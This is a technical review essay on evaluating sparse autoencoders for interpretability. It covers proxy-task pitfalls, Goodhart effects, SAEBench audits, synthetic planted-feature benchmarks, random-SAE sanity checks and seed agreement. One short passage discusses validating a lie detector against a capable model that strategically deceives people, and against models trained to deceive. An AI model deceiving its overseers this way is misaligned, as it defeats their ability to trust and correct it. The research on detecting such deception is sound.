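The correct dictionary has separate latents for capital and lowercase L, so a probe limited to one latent can detect only one of them. It classifies 250 of the 500 positives and all 500 negatives correctly, for 75% accuracy. With the merged dictionary, a one-latent probe scores 100%. A probe that can use two latents scores 100% with either dictionary. The wrong dictionary therefore scores at least as well as the correct one, because the task tests for "the letter L", a category that people use but this model doesn't.

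Adding a second task puts the correct dictionary ahead. In this task, the probe sees only the 500 Ls and classifies each as capital or lowercase. The correct dictionary scores 100% with one latent. The merged dictionary scores 50% because its latent is equally active on all the Ls. Averaged over the two tasks, the correct dictionary scores 87.5% and the merged one 75%.

However, a third dictionary beats both of them. It has one latent for any L and another for capital L, so it scores 100% on each task with a single latent. To make it fail, researchers would need a task such as picking out lowercase l from a mixture of 250 lowercase, 250 capitals and 500 other letters. The results with one latent would then be:

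| Latents in the dictionary | Is it an L? | Capital or lowercase? | Is it a lowercase l? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital L, lowercase l (correct) | 75% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| any L | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| any L, capital L | 100% | 100% | 75% | 92% |

After three tasks, the correct dictionary has only drawn level with a wrong one, and the next task could put either ahead.

Sparsity would break this tie correctly, because the third dictionary needs two active latents for a capital L and the correct one needs only one. But if the model's real features were "any L" and "capital L", sparsity would push an SAE towards separate latents for capital and lowercase. This is what happened with "short". The pair of latents in Gemma is therefore only weak evidence that the model separates the two cases.

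### Dictionaries that no probe can tell apart

Any set of tasks sorts tools into groups with equal scores. Adding a task can split a group, but refinement can at best select a group, not a tool within it. Researchers have to make that last choice on other grounds, such as how much compute each tool needs or which one they usually use. The top-scoring group also may not contain the correct tool, and it didn't on the first L task.

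Some groups stay together however many tasks researchers add. Write the values of the correct latents as a list $z$, and make a new dictionary by mixing them with any invertible matrix $A$, so that its latents are $Az$. A linear probe gives each latent a weight and adds up the results. For any weights $w$ on the original latents, there are weights on the mixed ones that give exactly the same answer:

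$$w z = (wA^{-1})(Az)$$

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that the best-fitting probes on the two dictionaries make identical predictions on every input, so any score based on those predictions is also identical. The third L dictionary is a mixture of this kind, since "any L" is "capital L" plus "lowercase l". A dictionary that scrambles thousands of latents at random is also one, though no one could interpret it.

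Limiting the number of latents in each probe offers a way out, because scrambling usually spreads a simple concept over many latents. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, with unlimited tasks, this can determine the correct features up to their order and scale. They need several conditions. One is that, for each feature, the tasks that don't depend on it must together depend on all the others. If $S$ is the set of features that a task depends on and there are $m$ features in total, this means that for every feature $j$,

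$$\bigcup_{S\,:\,j \notin S} S = \{1,\dots,m\} \setminus \{j\}$$

Separating the two L features requires one task that needs only the capital and another that needs only the lowercase. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023) proves that if every task relies on the same set of features, the tasks separate that set from all other features but not necessarily its members from one another. A benchmark of only spelling tasks might similarly isolate spelling without showing which spelling features the model has.

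Tasks that depend on several features must also weight them in varying proportions. "Is it an L?" always weights capital and lowercase equally, which is why a merged latent does so well on it. Human categories tend to be fixed combinations like this.

The hardest condition to meet is that each probe may use only as many latents as its task has relevant features. For the L tasks, that means two latents for "Is it an L?" and one for each of the others. With these limits, the correct dictionary scores 100% on all three tasks and the third dictionary fails on lowercase l. But researchers would have to know already that the model represents L with two features to set the limits. Lachapelle and colleagues also prove a version that fixes only the average number of latents per task, but the two dictionaries need the same average on these three tasks.

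They tested a practical version, which penalises probes for using more features, on artificial images of shapes with known properties. At some penalty strengths it recovered the properties well, even when they were strongly correlated. They left open how to choose the strength without already knowing the properties, and noted that checking predictions on new data wouldn't help.

Interventions could also distinguish between dictionaries that probes can't. In the third dictionary, suppressing "any L" on a capital L subtracts the lowercase direction from an activation that never contained it. This leaves the model in a state it wouldn't normally be in, whereas suppressing the correct latent only removes the capital L. The two dictionaries would therefore lead to different predictions about what the model does next.

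### Wentworth's argument for True Names

In 2022, John Wentworth illustrated Goodhart's law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it produced nails like lumps of steel. Wentworth argued that swapping one poor proxy for another isn't inevitable, but that a definition will survive heavy optimisation only if it captures the right concept. He called such a definition a True Name.

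One of his examples comes from secure electronics. Engineers want the radio waves that leak from a device to carry no information about the signals inside it. If they design for zero correlation between the two, an adversary may still extract information from subtler statistical patterns. With zero mutual information, knowing the radio waves doesn't change the probabilities of the internal signals, so an adversary can't learn anything about those signals by analyzing the waves.

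A commenter pointed out that zero mutual information with the radio waves is the right definition only if the adversary has just a radio receiver. Suppose the secret is a single bit, which is 1 when the radio signal and the device's electricity use differ and 0 when they match. If both vary at random, neither reveals anything about the secret on its own, but an adversary who can measure both can work it out.

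Another commenter objected that nobody can confirm from a finite number of measurements that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that small errors aren't the problem. Let $u$ be the goal and $\hat{u}$ a proxy that is never off by more than $\epsilon$. If $\hat{x}$ is the option that maximises the proxy and $x^*$ is the best option, then

$$u(\hat{x}) \ge \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \epsilon \ge \hat{u}(x^*) - \epsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\epsilon$$

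Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most $2\epsilon$, and a serious Goodhart failure requires a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. So his argument requires less than it first seems to. Interpretability researchers could use an imperfect definition of a feature as long as their score was nearly right for every tool the loop might reach, including strange ones. The one-latent L task doesn't meet this standard, because it lowers the correct dictionary's score by 25 points.

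Wentworth accepts that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Buyers could get good nails through competition and reputation long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. But people also got markets and codes badly wrong, often without knowing which parts mattered. He would recognise a True Name by its robust connections to other concepts. Physicists trust their definition of force largely because of how it relates to mass and acceleration. A definition of a feature should likewise imply the other things people expect of features.

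His argument seems strongest when applied to the SAE's training loss, which produced absorption. Training adjusts millions of weights to reduce this loss, so it optimizes far harder than a team does by comparing a few dozen finished SAEs. A rough task score may be good enough for choosing among a few tools, but it would be much less safe if AI agents ran the loop and tried many thousands.

### Testing the safeguards

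The obvious remedy is to add more tasks. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a model that helps show what this can achieve. In the model, the value of a situation depends on several quantities, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted quantity to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on it could go towards raising the proxy.

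In Neth's example, the true value is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, and the resource constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, with $x, y \ge 0$. Starting from $x = y = 3$, maximising $x$ leads to about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, so the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from $x = y = 2$ leads to the same point, but the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. An SAE with a fixed number of latents faces similar trade-offs, because a latent used for a concept in the benchmark isn't available for anything else. Optimising almost any sensible score could help a team with poor tools, but a team with good tools has more to lose.

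Adding tasks brings more concepts into the score, but Neth notes that even a set of proxies can miss what nobody can measure. Odd tasks may help more than natural ones. For instance, one task could give three points for a capital L and one for a lowercase l, and other tasks could use different proportions. No latent that merges the two letters would suit all of these tasks, and Lachapelle and colleagues' proof requires this kind of variety. However, researchers can design such tasks only around properties they can already label, so the tasks would help them divide a human category correctly but not discover an alien one.

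Held-out tasks, which play no part in choosing the tool, protect against picking one that scored well by luck, provided their errors are independent of the errors on the old tasks. But both sets of tasks can still share a bias. A team that chose an SAE by its latents for the letters A to M and then tested it on N to Z would find that the merged dictionaries scored best again. The held-out tasks need to differ in kind from the old ones. For example, if the old task was identifying a letter, the new one could be telling whether it is capital or lowercase.

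Researchers could instead draw tasks from the model's own surprising behaviour. Suppose the model spells words correctly when they begin with a capital L but often fails when they begin with a lowercase one. To predict these mistakes, a tool must distinguish the two cases, even if nobody had thought of them as separate concepts. This seems the best way to get beyond human categories, because the distinction comes from the model. But people notice only behaviour they didn't expect, so a feature that always produces unremarkable behaviour would never give rise to a task. Several internal variables might also explain the same surprise.

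The DeepMind team advises researchers to attack their own proxies by asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal and what would happen on different data. One way to do this is to build a deliberately wrong tool and see how well it scores. If even one such tool scores well, as the merged L dictionary does, the task can't support the strong claim. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the attacker may not have thought of the wrong tool that would succeed. For example, the designer of the lie-detector benchmark could try dozens of ways of phrasing an admission without thinking of a liar who never makes one.

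The team also advises replacing a proxy that stops working. The nail factory's planners did that, as did the imaginary researchers, who added a second L task and ended up with a different wrong dictionary in first place. Neth discusses a proof that repeatedly changing the proxy can lead to the best result, but this requires knowing how much each quantity matters at every stage, and anyone who knew that would hardly need a proxy. A strategy that requires less knowledge is to optimise until the true value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. But with a real language model, researchers can't directly observe whether the true value is rising or falling.

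### Knowing when a proxy has stopped tracking

In April 2026, a reviewer of the DeepMind team's approach agreed that proxy tasks are valuable but objected that the team hadn't explained how to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. He thought researchers were right to make a habit of attacking their own proxies, but argued that they still need a way to detect the problem before they have spent months optimising the wrong thing. Neth also considers this a difficult problem, because the harm may appear only after a delay and may have other causes.

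The objection seems right, but researchers can partly address it. They can keep a second, more demanding measure out of the refinement loop, such as how well a tool predicts the effects of new interventions, and check whether tools with higher task scores also do better on it. They should look mainly at the top scorers, because those are the tools researchers will be choosing between.

Even when nothing unusual is wrong, score and quality are less closely related among the top-scoring tools. In the earlier example, where luck varies as much as quality, their correlation is 0.71 across all tools but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. A correlation of zero or below would suggest a more serious failure than luck. But to distinguish 0.30 from zero with reasonable confidence, a team would need about 85 tools from the top 1%, which means building about 8,500. Most teams will have to rely on cruder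 signs, such as two scores that used to rise together and no longer do.

The team also has to avoid using the second measure to choose tools, because it would then become another target to optimize. Some goals have no good second measure. To check the lie detector, for example, researchers would need examples of a capable model strategically deceiving people and an independent way of knowing that it was doing so. They can test the detector on models trained to deceive, but then they have to assume that trained deception looks the same inside a model as deception the model arrived at by itself.

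## Checking whether higher scores mean truer features

Researchers have no list of a real model's features to compare an SAE with, but they can test the scores they use instead. They can plant known features in artificial data and check whether the SAEs that recover them best also score highest. They can also run one test repeatedly on the same SAE to see how much the result varies, and check whether SAEs that ought to fail score poorly.

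Most of these scores come from SAEBench, a set of eight evaluations. Karvonen and colleagues assembled it because earlier work had mostly relied on measures whose practical relevance was unclear. In May 2026 Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, published an audit of the scores meant to reflect an SAE's overall quality.

### Planting the features

The artificial data came from SynthSAEBench, a toolkit by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026). Its standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 planted features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. An artificial activation is the sum of the features that are present, about 34 on average. Some features are hundreds of times more common than others. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, such as animal, dog and golden retriever, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is. The SAEs train on the activations without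 access to the list of features.

Because the researchers do have the list, they can calculate two scores for how much of the truth an SAE has found. The first concerns directions. It pairs each decoder direction $w_j$ with a different planted direction $d_i$, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages the matches:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs. All the directions have length 1, so each product is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

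The second score, F1, concerns timing. It treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature it matches best. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a feature is present 160 times and its latent is active 100 times, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62.

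Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both truth scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but were poor at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit, which picks its latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained, was best at reconstruction but did badly on both truth scores. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations even better and recovered the features even less well, because it used accidental overlaps between directions. A refinement loop that selected for reconstruction would have kept Matching Pursuit and discarded Matryoshka.

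For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the same data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity each, and made artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. He then calculated the rank correlation between the SAEs' scores on each test and their truth scores. The correlation is 1 if the SAEs rank in the same order on both, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

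Sparse probing, which limits a probe to the $k$ most relevant latents, did best. The probe had to detect a single planted feature in some tasks and a combination of two or three in others. The combinations imitate human categories, such as "the letter L", that a model may represent with several features. The table gives the rank correlations with MCC.

| Task | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
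|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The second row fits the worry about the letter L. When the human category doesn't match a single feature, a probe with one latent measures SAE quality only moderately well, but allowing it more latents largely solves the problem. The figure of 0.49 is low because probing for single features with 16 latents was too easy to distinguish a fair SAE from a good one. Nearly every SAE scored above 99%, though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

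Sparse probing is also a poor measure of whether latents are active at the right times. On single features with 16 latents, its rank correlation with F1 was −0.22. The probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that is active far too often lowers the SAE's score only slightly.

### Two tests that remove latents

Spurious Correlation Removal, or SCR, tests whether an SAE isolates an unwanted concept well enough for researchers to delete it. They train a probe to recognise doctors, say, but only on biographies of male doctors and of women in another profession, so the probe can succeed by detecting gender. Then they set to zero the $N$ latents most associated with gender and test the probe on a balanced set of people. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this restores:

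$$\text{SCR} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{biased}}}{a_{\text{fair}} - a_{\text{biased}}}$$

In this formula, $a_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If the biased probe gets 65% before the deletion and 75% after it, and the fair probe gets 85%, SCR is 0.5.

Chanin included a perfect dictionary in this test, with latents that exactly matched the planted features. At the usual setting of $N = 10$ removed latents, it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The rank correlation between the scores and MCC was 0.65 at $N = 10$, but it fell to −0.31 at $N = 50$ and −0.64 at $N = 500$, so better SAEs tended to score worse at those two settings. One likely reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept in these tasks. Removing ten therefore deletes at least eight unrelated latents, while an SAE that spreads the concept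 over many latents benefits from a larger deletion.

Targeted Probe Perturbation, or TPP, tests whether an SAE separates related concepts. Researchers train a probe for each of four professions and find the $N$ latents whose removal most damages one probe, such as the one for nurses. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the other three. A drop of 20 percentage points for nurses and an average of 5 for the others would give a score of 0.15.

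At $N = 10$, TPP had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with MCC on features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. On rarer features that they were too small to learn, the correlation was 0.42, though a meaningful score should have shown none. Chanin also tracked TPP and SCR while training four SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B. TPP fell for all four as training went on when $N$ was 50 or more, but rose when $N$ was 10 or less. SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting. If the scores measured SAE quality, these declines would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests.

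He couldn't check two other SAEBench scores against planted features. The explanation score requires real text, because one language model describes a latent from examples and a second uses the description to predict when the latent is active. The other score, RAVEL, requires a real model, because it uses latents to change one fact the model gives about something and checks whether other facts stay the same. For example, it might make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

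### Telling two SAEs apart

A score that tracks the truth across 35 varied SAEs may still be too noisy to compare two similar ones. Chanin measured the noise by running each test five times on a single Gemma-2-2B SAE, changing only the random seed, which controls chance choices inside the test. If the results have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. For 95% confidence, the smallest difference that researchers should take seriously is

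$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The multiplier is 2.78 and not the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
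| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, one SAE would have to score nearly twice the average before a single comparison meant anything.

Noise does more harm when a team picks the winner of several comparisons. Suppose four SAEs are equally good, each with a true TPP score of 0.094, and the noise is 0.021. The highest of four random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner's expected score is

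$$0.094 + 1.03 \times 0.021 \approx 0.116$$

The winner's score is about 0.022 too high on average, which looks like an improvement of 23%. If the team tests the winner again, its expected score falls back to 0.094. If the team keeps the old score and builds four new variants that are no better, there is an even chance that one of them will beat it, because each of the eight SAEs is equally likely to have the highest score. The loop would then appear to make progress even though the tools were no better. Averaging five runs of the test for each SAE would cut the winner's expected excess from 0.022 to about 0.010.

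Chance also enters when researchers train the SAE, and running the test again doesn't remove it. Chanin took four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting and trained each three times with different seeds. He then split the variation in each of 34 scores into parts due to the variant, the training seed and fluctuations during training. For sparse probing with one latent and five datasets, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the seed for 71%. Only seven of the 34 scores showed a clear effect of the variant, and four of those were basic measures from SAE training, such as reconstruction error. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and two scores for sparse probing on 113 datasets, one with a single latent and one with five.

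On nine of the scores, a different variant came out best for each of the three seeds. Random choices among four variants would give this result 38% of the time, so the count doesn't prove much by itself, but it illustrates how a team that trains each variant once and publishes the winner could get a different winner with another seed. Different scores also gave different rankings. Their average rank correlation was 0.44 on four SAEs that Chanin had deliberately made different, but only 0.08 on the four similar variants. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that, with a dictionary of 16,000 latents, allowing 320 active latents at a time was always best on one set of probing tasks but not always best on SAEBench.

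Some of the field's progress is real. The gap in absorption between BatchTopK and Matryoshka was very large, and tests with planted features confirm that Matryoshka has the truer latents. The problem is with the small adjustments that make up most of the refinement loop.

Low noise doesn't guarantee that higher scores mean truer features either. On the four deliberately different SAEs, reconstruction error separated the designs more clearly than any other kind of score. The differences between SAEs were 14 times as large as the fluctuations during training, compared with about 6 times for sparse probing on 113 datasets and 1.8 times for the explanation score. A team that chose the most repeatable score would therefore pick reconstruction error, on which Matching Pursuit came first and which had already misled the field.

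### SAEs that ought to fail

Researchers can check a test on a real model by running it on a deliberately broken SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but wrote another latent's direction into the activation. The sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and the explanation score stayed at 0.790, because these tests measure only when latents are active. RAVEL did detect the damage, and its combined score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

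He also built an SAE with random weights and about the right number of active latents. It did worse than the trained SAE on every test but still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, where guessing would give about 0.5. A reader who used 0.5 as the baseline would wrongly conclude that the random SAE had learned something. Most of a trained SAE's score above 0.5 comes from having thousands of latents to choose from.

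In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs that were only partly random. They first planted 3,200 features of their own in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers expect in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK, which activates the same number of latents for every input, recovered 43%.

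They then trained SAEs on real activations while holding one part at or near its random starting values. One version had a frozen decoder, so each latent kept a random direction. A second had a frozen encoder, so each latent responded to a random pattern. A third had a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. For each test, the table compares the best of these versions with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE.

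| Test | Best partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.87 (soft-frozen decoder) | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.69 (frozen decoder) | 0.72 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.73 (soft-frozen decoder) | 0.72 |

If a good score proved that an SAE had learned the model's features, these gaps should have been large. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests can't prove this. They present the result as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

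That restraint seems right, because the comparison makes the random versions look better than they are. None of them did well on every task. The frozen decoder came close to the fully trained SAE on probing but scored only about 0.55 on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing. Across several models and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

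The soft-frozen decoder also has a good deal of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of lining up closely with a given feature, which is true. But they can tilt towards it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random start $r$ is almost exactly at right angles to any particular feature $f$, so the direction

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The trained SAEs in Chanin's audit had average matches between 0.56 and 0.79 on planted features, so 0.6 is not obviously a failure. This can't be the whole explanation, however. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the constraint to 0.95, which limits the tilt to about 0.31, RAVEL fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

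In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each latent and used the description to judge whether marks in a text showed where the latent was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model but were more clearly separated for the smallest models.

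A random network has learned no concepts, but it still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, and a latent that is active on one word is easy to describe. When the researchers replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise, the scores dropped to about chance. They also found that latents in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers held more abstract concepts, while latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

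Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE with a latent for one word might be describing a random network correctly, because most of the information such a network carries is the identity of the word. The result is therefore evidence against using the explanation score to show that a model has learned concepts, but much weaker evidence against the SAE itself.

The same score can miss failures like that of the female-name latent, which isn't active on "Lily". In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then counted how often the latent was active on them. Among 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from texts that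 did activate the latent, compared with 83% for real examples, so the new texts were mostly fair tests. On average, latents in SAEs with larger dictionaries were active on fewer of the new texts, so a team that kept enlarging its SAE to improve reconstruction would make this problem worse.

### Losing to simpler methods

In 2025, SAEs did worse than much simpler tools in a series of comparisons. As Chanin summarises them, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary probes on raw activations, even when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data, conditions in which a good dictionary might have been expected to help. Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a steering benchmark, and found that SAEs did worse than both prompting and a direction computed by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from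 those on another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similarly disappointing results on a safety-related probing task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. When they used labelled data to choose and name the latents, SAE steering came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a form of extra training that adjusts a small number of added weights. This suggests that the SAEs contained better latents for steering than the original procedure had selected. However, the improved method needed labels, and working without labels had been one of the main attractions of SAEs.

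The probing results also depend on how the experiments are set up. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, points out that studies favourable and unfavourable to SAEs differ in how they combine activations across a text, which latents they select and what they compare against. In the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAEs seemed to have an advantage when the probe could use latents from the whole text, but the advantage shrank once the ordinary probe could also use every token.

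Even when an SAE clearly loses to a probe, that is weak evidence that the model has no real features for the SAE to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ordinary probes on their artificial activations, where the features were real by design. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, and the best SAEs reached about 0.88. A probe trains on labels for one concept, while an SAE has to find all the features at once without labels. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares representations of the same data by training the same kind of probe on each and testing it on new combinations of features. The representation that used the true dictionary did best, but SAE latents did no better than raw activations. Knowing the real features helped with the task, but the SAEs did not supply them in a usable form.

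Losing to an ordinary probe does show that an SAE doesn't fully match the task. If one latent were active exactly when the labelled concept was present, a probe on that latent would make no mistakes, and no other probe could beat it. So either the SAE has captured the concept imprecisely or the model has no single feature for it, and the comparison alone can't distinguish these explanations. If a model represents capital and lowercase L separately, for example, an ordinary probe may win by combining them into a human category that isn't one of the model's features.

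Comparing how well different methods steer a model provides even less evidence about which features it has. People can change a model's behavior with a prompt without knowing any of its features, so prompting's success isn't evidence about what those features are. A latent could match a real feature and still be a poor way to control the output.

The losses more seriously weaken the argument that a tool's success would be a coincidence if it hadn't found real concepts. If a probe on raw activations or a well-written prompt does the job equally well, the SAE's success needs no special explanation and gives no reason to think its individual latents are the model's own concepts.

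### Whether better benchmarks would settle it

One improvement to SAEBench has already worked. The original sparse-probing test used five datasets. A later version, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, uses 113 and chooses the probe's settings more carefully. With one latent, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs fell from 0.035 to 0.004, a roughly ninefold improvement. If the noise came only from the choice of datasets, and each contributed independently, the larger number would explain a factor of

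$$\sqrt{113/5} \approx 4.8$$

The better probe settings may account for much of the rest. Researchers have also begun to use the new version with repeated training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), published in October, reports averages over the 113 tasks and the spread over five training seeds. One of its SAEs scored 0.765, with a spread of 0.004. Readers can use the spread to judge whether a difference between scores is likely to persist across training runs.

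Researchers can also build controls into the score, as Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They measure how well latents match human labels and subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary gets more matches by chance. They also make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is striped or plain, and check that the matching latents switch on or off. Of the measures they tried, only these two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, so choosing a size by matching alone would have made the dictionaries too large.

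These repairs make it much harder for an SAE to score well by luck or while broken, but the scores still depend on human categories. Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with concepts that people recognise, which is a reasonable goal for someone who has to read the results, and all 113 probing datasets have human labels. The new probing test also gives the same score, 0.881, whether the decoder is intact or shuffled, so researchers need to pair the test with one that intervenes on the model.

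Planted features avoid the need for human labels, but only because researchers decide in advance what a feature is. In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a single direction, and activations are sums of these directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real concepts may not be single directions, and that they had to choose the number of features, their correlations and their hierarchies without knowing the right values. They estimate that features in the standard version are about as crowded as they would be in Gemma-2-2B if that model had a billion features, but nobody knows how many it has.

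They therefore present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE design that can't find features when they fit the assumptions behind SAEs exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. Failures on the benchmark are worth taking seriously, and they can't be blamed on real features not being directions. But a good score is much less reason to trust a design. In the simplest experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. On real activations, partly random versions of TopK and the other designs still came close to the fully trained versions, and the researchers suspect that TopK succeeded in the simple experiment because of the simple data.

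The choice of truth score can matter as much as the choice of data. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, using their own training settings and a score based on how close each planted feature is to its nearest latent. TopK scored highest, at 0.64, and Matryoshka lowest, at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't include TopK, had found Matryoshka the best of their designs on the same kind of data. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because an SAE's latents can mostly match something real and still miss most of the features. But a team looking for the design that finds truer features would draw opposite conclusions about Matryoshka from the two tests, even though all the planted features were known in both.

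Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a way to test the assumptions themselves, which they leave to future work. Researchers could build artificial data on several different theories of what features are, such as single directions or curved surfaces, and train SAEs on each kind. If only the SAEs trained on one kind of data behaved like SAEs trained on real models, that would be evidence for the theory behind that data. SynthSAEBench already reproduces several patterns from real models, including Matryoshka's combination of good probing and poor reconstruction. These matches only modestly support the idea that a model's real features are directions until someone shows that data built on a rival theory doesn't produce the same patterns.

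## Comparing independent routes to the same concepts

If refinement is bringing SAEs closer to a model's own features, separately trained SAEs should increasingly find the same ones. Physicists came to trust air thermometers partly because two of them, filled to different pressures, gave nearly the same readings. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check on a real model without labels or any knowledge of its features.

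Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If two SAEs divide the same activations in different ways, at most one of them can give the complete list of the model's features. If they agree, both may be right or both may have the same error.

### Pairing the latents of two SAEs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 12 in another. Researchers first have to pair latents across the SAEs, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so a high similarity almost never arises by chance. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

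Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, set a widely used standard for calling two latents the same. They paired the latents twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. This threshold is not especially strict, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two directions.

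### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to explain. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in another run was active on fragments of longer words. So being easy to explain doesn't show that a latent would appear in a second run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully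 divides up the activations, but that people shouldn't treat its latents as a universal list of what the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They measure agreement between two SAEs by the average similarity of their paired decoder directions. This is the same calculation as the MCC score for planted features, with a second SAE in place of the planted features. On Pythia-160M the average reached 0.80. It was 0.51 for the latents that were active least often and rose to 0.96 for those active most often.

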